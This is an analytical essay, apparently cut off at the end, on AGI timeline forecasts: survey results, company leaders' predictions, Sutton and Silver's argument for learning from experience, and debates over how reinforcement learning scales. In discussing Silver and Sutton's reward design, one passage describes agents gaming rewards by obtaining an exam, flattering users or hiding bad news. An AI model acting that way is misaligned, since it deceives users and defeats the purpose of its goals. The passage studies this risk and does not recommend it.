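In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A commenter on an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner took this to mean that most experts expect AGI to take a long time.

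The result is some evidence for that view, since AGI will probably take longer if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet. But the question was not about timing, and a respondent could think that scaling would fail and still expect a new method within five years. "Current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards were only a few months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether more of that training counted as scaling up or as something new.

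A method that is inadequate for AGI could also bring it closer. If scaled-up models automate much of AI research, as Cotra came to expect in 2022, they might find the missing idea themselves. The 76% figure is a good measure of doubt about scaling in early 2025, but it is compatible with AGI arriving in 2030 or in 2060.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about nearer and more precise events than most researcher surveys cover. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events, mostly in politics and world affairs.

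The experts disagree so widely that their average forecast is a poor guide to what any one of them believes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

Not all the panel's results are plain probabilities either. One question asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a scenario of rapid progress as the closest match to reality. The answer was 23%, which the panel's first report misstated as the probability experts gave to that scenario. An expert could answer 23% because they gave rapid progress a 23% chance and expected everyone to recognise it, or because they were sure of moderate progress but thought 23% of the panel would call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after criticism from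 the blogger titotal, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later checked the forecasts against events. On most questions, progress was faster than all three groups had expected:

- **FrontierMath**, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
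- **LiveCodeBench Pro**, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average for every group. The best score had reached 53% a year before that.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the total had reached $100 billion by July.
- **Use at work.** Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

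The forecast looks too low even if OpenAI's revenue was only about $50 billion a year, the smaller of two reported figures. Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion. Companies count revenue in different ways, and Axios reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI was too high.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. One reason may be that superforecasters rely on how often similar events have happened before. That method usually works in politics, where most years resemble the last, but it works badly when a trend is speeding up.

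The superforecasters adjusted their forecasts, however. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. The groups also forecast how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, and their medians were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published a much longer result for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed, and Todd says AI reached three hours in April.

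Todd expected a horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, and the horizon keeps doubling every 135 days as it did in 2025, AI will reach eight hours about two months later. That would be about a year before the superforecasters' date and about three years before the experts' date.

### Company leaders and their staff

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early. He estimated that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

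AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less kind to prominent forecasters. In September 2026 it had graded five predictions and counted only one success, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
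- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

These accounts differ partly because the Ledger deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. It also marks each prediction right or wrong at its deadline, whereas Todd considers how late the event was. Amodei missed his deadline, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast looks premature rather than baseless. Hinton's 2016 prediction is a much worse miss, because radiologists are still in demand ten years later. Five predictions are too few for the 20% success rate to mean much.

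Company leaders see unreleased models, which should help them forecast. They also have a financial interest in exciting investors and customers, and the two influences are hard to separate. Their staff are optimistic too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers thought so about their own.

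The staff's own experience with AI may explain part of this difference. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff reported doing some task in a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of other Americans. Staff at an AI company have better tools and do work that suits those tools, so they may be right about their own jobs but not about everyone else's. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company.

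### Were nearly all forecasters too slow?

Todd makes a good case that most forecasters underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and autumn 2026. The largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where rewards are verifiable. Questions about surgery or house wiring might have led to a different conclusion. In 2022 and 2023, researchers predicted later dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople than they had in 2016, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers. A forecaster who greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath may have been about right about robots, or even overestimated their progress.

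Forecasts of the wider economy were also better than forecasts of benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. The companies' revenue grew faster than expected, but $100 billion is still small in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. These results matter for definitions of AGI that require economically valuable work, since solving a famous problem doesn't show that a system can replace an accountant.

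The forecasts cover a short period, and the misses are not independent. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so he underestimated progress on several questions at once. Forecasters who shared his uncertainty would have made the same mistake. Misses that share a cause are much weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses.

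Todd identifies another shared mistake, which was expecting benchmark scores to rise in equal steps. A score that starts at 5% and doubles every six months reaches 80% in two years. A forecaster who saw the first rise, from 5% to 10%, and expected another five points every six months would predict only 25%. This error is easy to correct once noticed, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected it at the end of 2025.

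Forecasters have also revised their longer-range dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The recent misses are a good reason to move dates for automated programming and mathematics earlier, but a weaker reason to move the researchers' 2047 date as much, because its definition includes every physical task and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

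## Sutton and Silver's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver have published a detailed argument that AI will surpass people by learning from its own experience, but they say little in it about when this will happen. Surveys of researchers, by contrast, produce many dates and few reasons. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has given some probabilities. Silver, his former student, has said much less about dates.

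### Sutton's probabilities

In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of conference slides whose latest data come from 2014, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. He thought the main reason it might never arrive was that humanity destroyed itself first. He supported the dates with Hans Moravec's chart, which showed computing power per $1,000 doubling every 18 months.

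The slides also extended a trend in the strength of Go programs, which pointed to a computer world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The trend came from programs that searched by sampling possible games, and AlphaGo added deep networks to this search. Sutton was right that scalable methods would win at Go, but he could not predict from the trend when someone would improve the method.

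He has since repeated the forecast with one change:

| When | What Sutton was forecasting | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Human-level AI | 25% | 50% |
| March 2025 | Human-like intelligence | 25% | 50% |
| July 2026 | A deep understanding of intelligence | 10% | 50% |

The 2025 figures come from an interview in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. Jin (金, 2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* that Sutton gave the 2026 figures at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China.

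Sutton's original 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 should have fallen simply because time passed without it. Suppose the 25% was spread evenly over the 15 years from 2015 to 2030. By March 2025, about 17 of those 25 percentage points belonged to years that had already passed. The remaining chance should then have been (25 − 17) ÷ (100 − 17), or about 10%, by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. Repeating the old numbers therefore made the forecast bolder, as it did with Legg's fixed date. By July 2026 the same calculation gives 7% and 38%, so Sutton's new figure for 2030 is close to what his old forecast implied, while his figure for 2040 is still higher. The corrections would be smaller if he had originally put more of the probability near 2030.

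In June 2025, between these two forecasts, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to the National University of Singapore's account of the lecture, *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). That suggests 2055 or later, at least 15 years after his median for human-level AI. The statements are consistent if he expects a long gap between human-level and superintelligent machines. He may also have been speaking loosely. His original forecast put 40% of the probability after 2040, so a timeline of several decades doesn't contradict it. Hu (胡, 2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton said at the 2026 conference that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. The probabilities are a better guide to his view than any of these remarks.

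The event that Sutton's probabilities refer to is less clear. The slides define human-level AI as what happens when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to create beings as intelligent as themselves, but the 2026 forecast mentions only the understanding. If a company trained a system that could do all human cognitive work but knew little about how it worked, the system would meet Legg's definition of AGI but might not count as the event Sutton forecast.

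### Reward as a sufficient goal

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the most general version of the argument in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal may require many skills in a complex environment. In one of their examples, a squirrel that aims only to eat well has to recognise nuts, climb to them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. An agent that became good enough at getting the reward would acquire all the abilities it needed, so developers would not need a separate theory of each one.

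Even if this is true, it implies nothing about when general intelligence will be built. Natural selection is the clearest case of a simple criterion producing general intelligence, and Cotra roughly estimated the computation involved at 10⁴¹ operations. The 2021 paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. A forecast also needs a reason to think that suitable data, rewards and algorithms are within reach.

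Silver and Sutton tried to supply that reason in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience". They thought existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation for superhuman agents, but they gave no year for when such agents would arrive. They called the transition to the new era "imminent", meaning that experience would soon become the main source of improvement in AI, which could happen long before anyone built AGI.

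### Experience in place of human data

Silver and Sutton begin their essay by arguing that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also can't contain a theorem that nobody has thought of. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because it improves as the agent does. A Go program that plays itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it gets stronger, whereas a fixed set of exercises eventually becomes too easy.

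The obvious alternative is synthetic data, training material generated by programs. Sutton called this "a big mistake" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview by partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Khurram Javed, his former student and current business partner, said that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. A company that wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as bats do, would first need experts to work out what the drone should learn. When the interviewers pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators.

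Javed is right that building good practice environments takes a lot of human work. But that work may be worth doing for the most valuable tasks, and people will have less of it to do if AI systems learn to build the environments themselves.

Since the essay appeared, language models trained with verifiable rewards have solved problems that no person had solved. This supports part of the essay's argument by showing that practice can take a system beyond its human data. But these models were first pretrained on human data, so their success is much stronger evidence for adding experience to pretraining than for replacing pretraining.

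Physical experience is also slow. OpenAI Five practised Dota for 45,000 simulated years in ten months. Collecting as much experience from robots in the same time would require 54,000 of them running day and night. Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug would still need trials, which take time. They present this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI self-improvement, but it is also a reason to expect autonomous work in medicine later.

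Sutton and Silver propose to make up for the shortage of experience with a world model, which the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. A health assistant, for example, might predict how joining a gym would change a user's sleep, and compare many such plans without trying them all. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said that the field had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample, and the Atari program EfficientZero is one. Javed makes the narrower and more defensible claim that nobody has done this with abstract concepts that the agent discovered for itself.

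### Rewards and reasoning without human judges

Silver and Sutton want rewards to measure what an action causes. If an expert scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the reward depends on the expert's opinion. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward measures a consequence, even though it comes from a person. Many other measurements could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate.

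An agent can exploit any of these. One rewarded for a student's exam results might do best by getting hold of the exam. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward as the agent learns:

1. The user gives a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward.
3. The agent learns to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes how it combines the measurements.

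If the agent persuaded the user to walk all night, the step count would rise but satisfaction would fall, and the network would learn to give steps less weight. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone meets a goal but defeats its purpose. They admit this method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

This is a sensible answer where mistakes are visible and reversible. It works less well where users can't tell when something has gone wrong, because an agent can also exploit measurements of satisfaction, for instance by flattering users or hiding bad news. It also brings back some of the dependence on human judgment that Sutton and Silver wanted to remove. An agent doing research in a new field might produce results faster than people could judge their value.

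The essay's last premise is that agents should not have to reason as people do. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find more efficient ones through experience. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

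This is a strong argument for letting agents run experiments but a weak one for non-human reasoning, because the people who overturned the old theories thought in human languages and mathematics. Language models can run experiments too. Silver and Sutton may still be right that other forms of reasoning would be faster, but they concede that these could be harder for people to interpret.

### Learning that does not stop

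Sutton thinks it odd that his field needs the term "continual learning", because people and animals learn whenever they act. He uses the term for a system that keeps updating its weights from its own stream of experience for as long as it operates. A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it.

His reason is the "big world hypothesis", which Javed wrote up as a paper. The world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation. The agent therefore has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Javed gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

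Neural networks are bad at learning from one new example at a time. An update that fits the new example also changes weights that older skills depend on, which can destroy those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies are to train on large batches or to mix in old data, as the 2013 Atari-playing program did by storing its last million steps.

Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" and described a two-part cure. The first part gives every weight its own step size, the α in the tic-tac-toe rule, and has the system learn these too. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change. The second part keeps adding new units with random weights and tests whether they are useful. Ordinary training introduces random weights only at the start, and Sutton thinks a network eventually uses up the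 variety they provide.

Sutton and his colleagues published a version of the second part, called continual backpropagation, in *Nature* in 2024. It mainly addressed a different problem, the way networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things, so it is not strong evidence that the researchers have solved forgetting. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts "in the next couple years". Javed added that developers could not apply the method to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn at the same time as it learns everything else.

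Sutton himself considers continual learning unsolved, but AGI may not need it in the strict form he wants. The 2025 essay defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include an agent that keeps its weights fixed and adapts through the text in its context window. GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games this way, but nobody knows whether it can replace years of learning on a job.

Some companies do change a model's weights after release. Javed mentioned Cursor, which makes programming software and updates its autocomplete model with data from many users. He accepted this as continual learning but considered it inefficient, because an individual user cannot teach their own copy something specific. His objection matters most for jobs that depend on private or local knowledge.

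### The dispute over language models

Sutton doubts that language models will lead to "full intelligence". He told Sequoia that they are an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He considers them both a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson". They showed how much a method can gain from more computation, but they depend on a limited supply of human knowledge, and he expects this to hold them back.

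He does not object in principle to starting with prior knowledge, but he complains that, in practice, researchers who are fond of human knowledge tend to neglect learning. This complaint was stronger before developers began training language models extensively with reinforcement learning. Javed said that any amount of pretraining was fine, and that the big disagreement was over letting models learn afterwards.

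AlphaZero's success at Go is the best evidence for starting without human data, but Go is unusually easy to start learning from random play. When two random players meet, one of them still wins, so the network gets a useful reward from its first game. A random network gets no such reward when it tries to write programs, which is why pretraining is so useful for programming.

Sutton's possible alternative is based on how babies learn. In July 2026 he told reporters that babies play with a toy until they stop learning from it, then get bored and turn to something else. *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (Jin 金, 2026) records Sutton's proposal to build agents that measure their own progress and treat it as a reward. Such an agent could learn useful skills long before it completed any difficult task. But people take years to become useful programmers, even with help from parents and schools, and a machine that started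 from nothing would have to compete with models that already write good code.

The interviewers at Sequoia similarly said that schools pass on 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than anyone could acquire it from experience. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture, as part of their experience. This is reasonable, but accepting it means dropping most of the case against pretraining. The remaining dispute is about whether learning from culture or learning from the agent's own experience should come first, and about how a system finds ideas that its culture lacks.

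### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a new London company, in January 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion that April, the largest seed investment in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Three of the six people who joined as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves, beyond the limits of human-generated data.

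Ineffable Intelligence has not said when it expects to succeed. Sequoia, one of its main investors, calls the timeline to superintelligence uncertain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. In late 2026 the company had published no papers, demonstrations or roadmap, according to *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* by FutureSearch, an outside forecaster. FutureSearch put the median date for a first public result at November 2027, with an 80% interval from April 2027 to September 2029. Its median date for a model that could compete with the best was March 2034. It based these estimates partly on the late start of the company's main computing cluster, in June 2026.

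Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton called deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wrote that they needed fundamentally new ideas. In their 2025 essay, he and Silver had considered existing technology a good enough foundation. Sutton's gloomier view in 2026 fits his lower probability for 2030.

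Oak Lab's research follows the Alberta Plan, a 12-step programme that Sutton and two colleagues published in 2022. Continual deep learning is the second step, and the later steps concern abstraction. Sutton's design for the finished agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that continues until some condition is met, such as walking until reaching a door. The agent notices a feature of its situation that might be worth controlling, sets itself the problem of bringing it about, and learns an option that does so. It then learns what usually follows from that option, which allows it to plan in large steps instead of individual muscle movements. According to Hu, Sutton admitted that nobody can build this yet.

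The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). Javed said this was impossible with current memory chips but might become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported him by calculating that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, which would reduce a system's power needs from 2,000 watts to 20. The same trend gives only a tenfold improvement in five years, and the calculation assumes that someone could already build the agent at 2,000 watts.

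The two companies are testing different versions of the idea. Ineffable plans to use a lot of computing power, including Nvidia chips rented from Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). It has also advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer". Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation of the world is "microscopic", and Javed said that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves. Sutton's non-profit Openmind Research Institute is working with a Chinese company on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where robots tough enough to survive months of trial and error will learn from the physical world. If Ineffable succeeds with simulated worlds that people designed, its success will support learning without human data but count against Sutton and Javed's view of simulation.

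### Results that would support or weaken the case

FutureSearch gives a 51% chance that Ineffable's first major result will come from games or simulated environments. Such a result would only weakly support Sutton and Silver's case, because reinforcement learning has succeeded in games for decades without extending to open-ended work. It would be much more impressive if an agent that began without human data learned to program or run a laboratory as well as a pretrained model, at a similar cost.

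A good test for Oak Lab would be whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar job over several months, keep its earlier skills, and outperform a language model that has fixed weights but keeps good notes. Sutton has suggested a harder milestone, a robot with general skills that masters a basic movement after experiencing it once. He also hopes to solve continual deep learning within a couple of years, which can be checked sooner. If continual deep learning still fails on large networks in 2028 or 2029, his estimate of a 50% chance by 2040 will look optimistic.

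The case would also weaken if language-model agents learned new jobs over many months with fixed weights or occasional updates. Continual learning in Sutton's sense would then make AI cheaper or more adaptable, but AGI would not depend on it. The case for doing without human data would also weaken if Ineffable started from a pretrained model.

Sutton now gives human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, so its absence then would be no evidence against him. It would be a bigger problem for him if language models reached that level by then, although he could still argue that the people who built them did not understand the intelligence they had created.

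## The forecast that reinforcement learning would take language models to AGI by 2030

By early 2025 some forecasters were more optimistic about language models than Sutton and thought they might reach AGI by about 2030, because developers had learned to train them on problems as well as on text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. Critics replied that the method wasted so much computation that its gains would soon fade. Over the next year and a half, several people in the argument changed their forecasts by years, and one changed direction twice.

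### Rewarding the attempts that pass

The training starts with a pretrained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, a common version of the loop works like this:

1. The model writes many attempts, say 16. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
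3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If only one attempt passes, it counts for about +0.94, so rare successes have more influence. If all 16 pass or all fail, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

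In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, largely in this way. The model learned to check its work, go back after a mistake and try another approach, although DeepSeek did not reward these habits directly. Developers can also train a new model on its predecessor's correct solutions, and the new model can then solve harder problems and produce more training data.

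### Four drivers that would last until 2028

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, meaning AI that matches people at most knowledge work. Reinforcement learning was one of four drivers of progress, and he expected all four to last until about 2028.

| Driver | Position in early 2025 | Expected by about 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Effective compute growing 12-fold a year | 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, at a cost of about $10 billion |
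| Reinforcement learning | About $1 million spent on this stage for DeepSeek-R1 | Up to $1 billion, or a thousand times as much |
| Longer reasoning | Useful thinking for the equivalent of about an hour | The equivalent of a month, and later a year |
| Agent software | Tasks that take a person just under an hour | Tasks that take several weeks |

Effective compute grew 12-fold a year because developers used about four times as much computation each year, and better algorithms made that computation about three times as effective. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase takes five years. Effective compute grew by the same factor between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4.

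Agent software gives a model a memory and tools such as a web browser, and feeds the result of each action back to it. Todd thought that small gains in reliability could make agents useful quite suddenly. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of completing a 20-step task. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, so an agent that corrects its mistakes could succeed as often with lower per-step reliability.

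Todd expected the drivers of AI progress to weaken soon after 2028. A training run ten times larger would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and AI chips would need 40% of American electricity, up from the 4% they were already on course to use by then. He concluded that either AGI would arrive by around 2030 or progress would slow significantly. If 2030 passes without AGI, someone who follows his reasoning should therefore move the date back by much more than a year or two.

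The best objection Todd found was that reinforcement learning needs clear, quick results, while most jobs consist largely of vague, long tasks that depend on a lot of context. If coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Todd's main reply was that the length of the tasks AI could complete was rising steadily. He also thought models might handle long tasks by breaking them into short ones.

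In October 2026 Todd reviewed the article and found that all four drivers had kept working. He judged that about three of his projections for the end of 2026 were on track and that three or four had underestimated progress. For example, he had extrapolated a 50% time horizon of six hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed early in the year.

This is good evidence that the four drivers together were strong enough, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The timing of benchmark gains offers a clue. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) cites an Epoch AI index of 40 benchmarks that has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though Wiblin adds that other ways of reading the data show a smaller acceleration.

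### How much computation reinforcement learning needs

In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When the model used about 100 times as much computation for thinking, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used about 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose from roughly 33% to 66%, about half the gain.

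Reinforcement learning therefore needed twice as many tenfold increases as thinking did to produce the same gain. Ten times as much training had about the same effect as three times as much thinking, and 10,000 times as much training had the same effect as 100 times as much thinking. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, roughly fitted this rule, with a 10,000-fold increase in training raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

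Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computation as the one before. Earlier research suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times as much inference computation to get the same benefit. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning computation.

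Companies could accept such poor returns at first because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning affects the total cost of training.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total, relative to pretraining alone | Increase in total cost from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
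| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the 100% row by July 2025. Ord thought one more tenfold increase from there might be worthwhile, but that growth would no longer be cheap after that. Repeating the Grok 4 run at a million times the size would require five data centres for every chip in the original data centre, and five years of the world's electricity.

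If Ord was right, developers would have to get further gains mainly by running models for longer on each query. That adds a cost every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer thinking is often cheaper, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes OpenAI had stripped of numbers. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one smaller experiment, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase as the standard one. OpenAI had little reason to look for such improvements while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs.

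Epoch AI also points out that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens (word fragments) to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. A task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might therefore cost $500 two years later.

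A slope twice as steep would halve the number of tenfold steps, so the million-fold increase would shrink to a thousandfold one. But if a company already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, even that would multiply its total training cost by about 500. Epoch AI's objections are strong enough to undermine Ord's number, but reinforcement learning would still be expensive.

Ord's estimate also weakens Todd's forecast less than it seems to. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, half the six that Ord thought equalled a GPT generation. Todd was counting on three other drivers as well.

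Ord feared that developers might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. Progress in 2026 counts against this, but it doesn't refute his estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, because companies also improved their algorithms and pretraining. Wiblin lists as one of the main discoveries of 2026 that longer thinking had contributed less than people believed. That also counts against Ord's view that longer thinking was the main source of gains still available.

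### One bit per attempt

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, offers an explanation for the waste. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, learning the result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

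The average information from a pass/fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when half the attempts pass. When 1% pass, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because most results are fails, which were already predictable from the model's record. If a teacher instead showed the model a correct answer that it had given a 1% chance, the model would receive 6.64 bits, about 80 times as much.

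The gap is wider after accounting for the length of an attempt. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, which Ord estimates carries up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits later on. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it receives its single bit, so pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token. For a task that takes a person an hour or two, an attempt could run to a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about three million.

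Low success rates also hinder training. If a model has a 1% pass rate and makes 16 attempts at each problem, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, so the model would learn nothing from most problems.

However, the argument is based on the number of bits, regardless of how useful they are. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, which is useless for almost any job. A pass or fail in reinforcement learning is always relevant to the goal, and it may also correct a habit that the model uses in thousands of other tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar concession, and adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn rather than measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit can also raise the limit.

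Success rates also rise during training. A model that improves from 1% to 50% on a set of problems gets about 12 times as much information from each attempt. Developers can keep it near 50% by choosing harder problems as it improves, and pretraining means it rarely starts from nothing. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time. But harder problems usually need longer attempts. A model that already passes 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as at 1%, and a business might need it to reach 99.9%.

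Even if the waste is real, it doesn't alone explain the poor returns that Ord found. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation, its progress would start later but rise just as steeply with each tenfold increase in computation. The slope would be shallower only if the waste grew during training. Longer attempts could make it grow, and DeepSeek-R1's attempts did get longer during training, but this probably explains only part of the difference in slope.

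Ord also suggested that reinforcement learning, which provides so little information per attempt, might produce great skill in the areas developers choose and much less elsewhere. Pretraining had given models many abilities that nobody planned, because it covers everything people write about. He therefore thought that high scores on chosen benchmarks would mean less than they used to. This could be a bigger problem for a forecast of AGI than the cost of training, because AGI has to cover tasks that nobody trained for.

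### Greenblatt changes direction twice

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. When the eight-hour time horizons he had thought plausible did not arrive by August 2025, he gave lower chances of AI fully automating AI research by 2029 or 2033, though he later raised the first of them:

| Forecast made | Chance by the start of 2029 | Chance by the start of 2033 |
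|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
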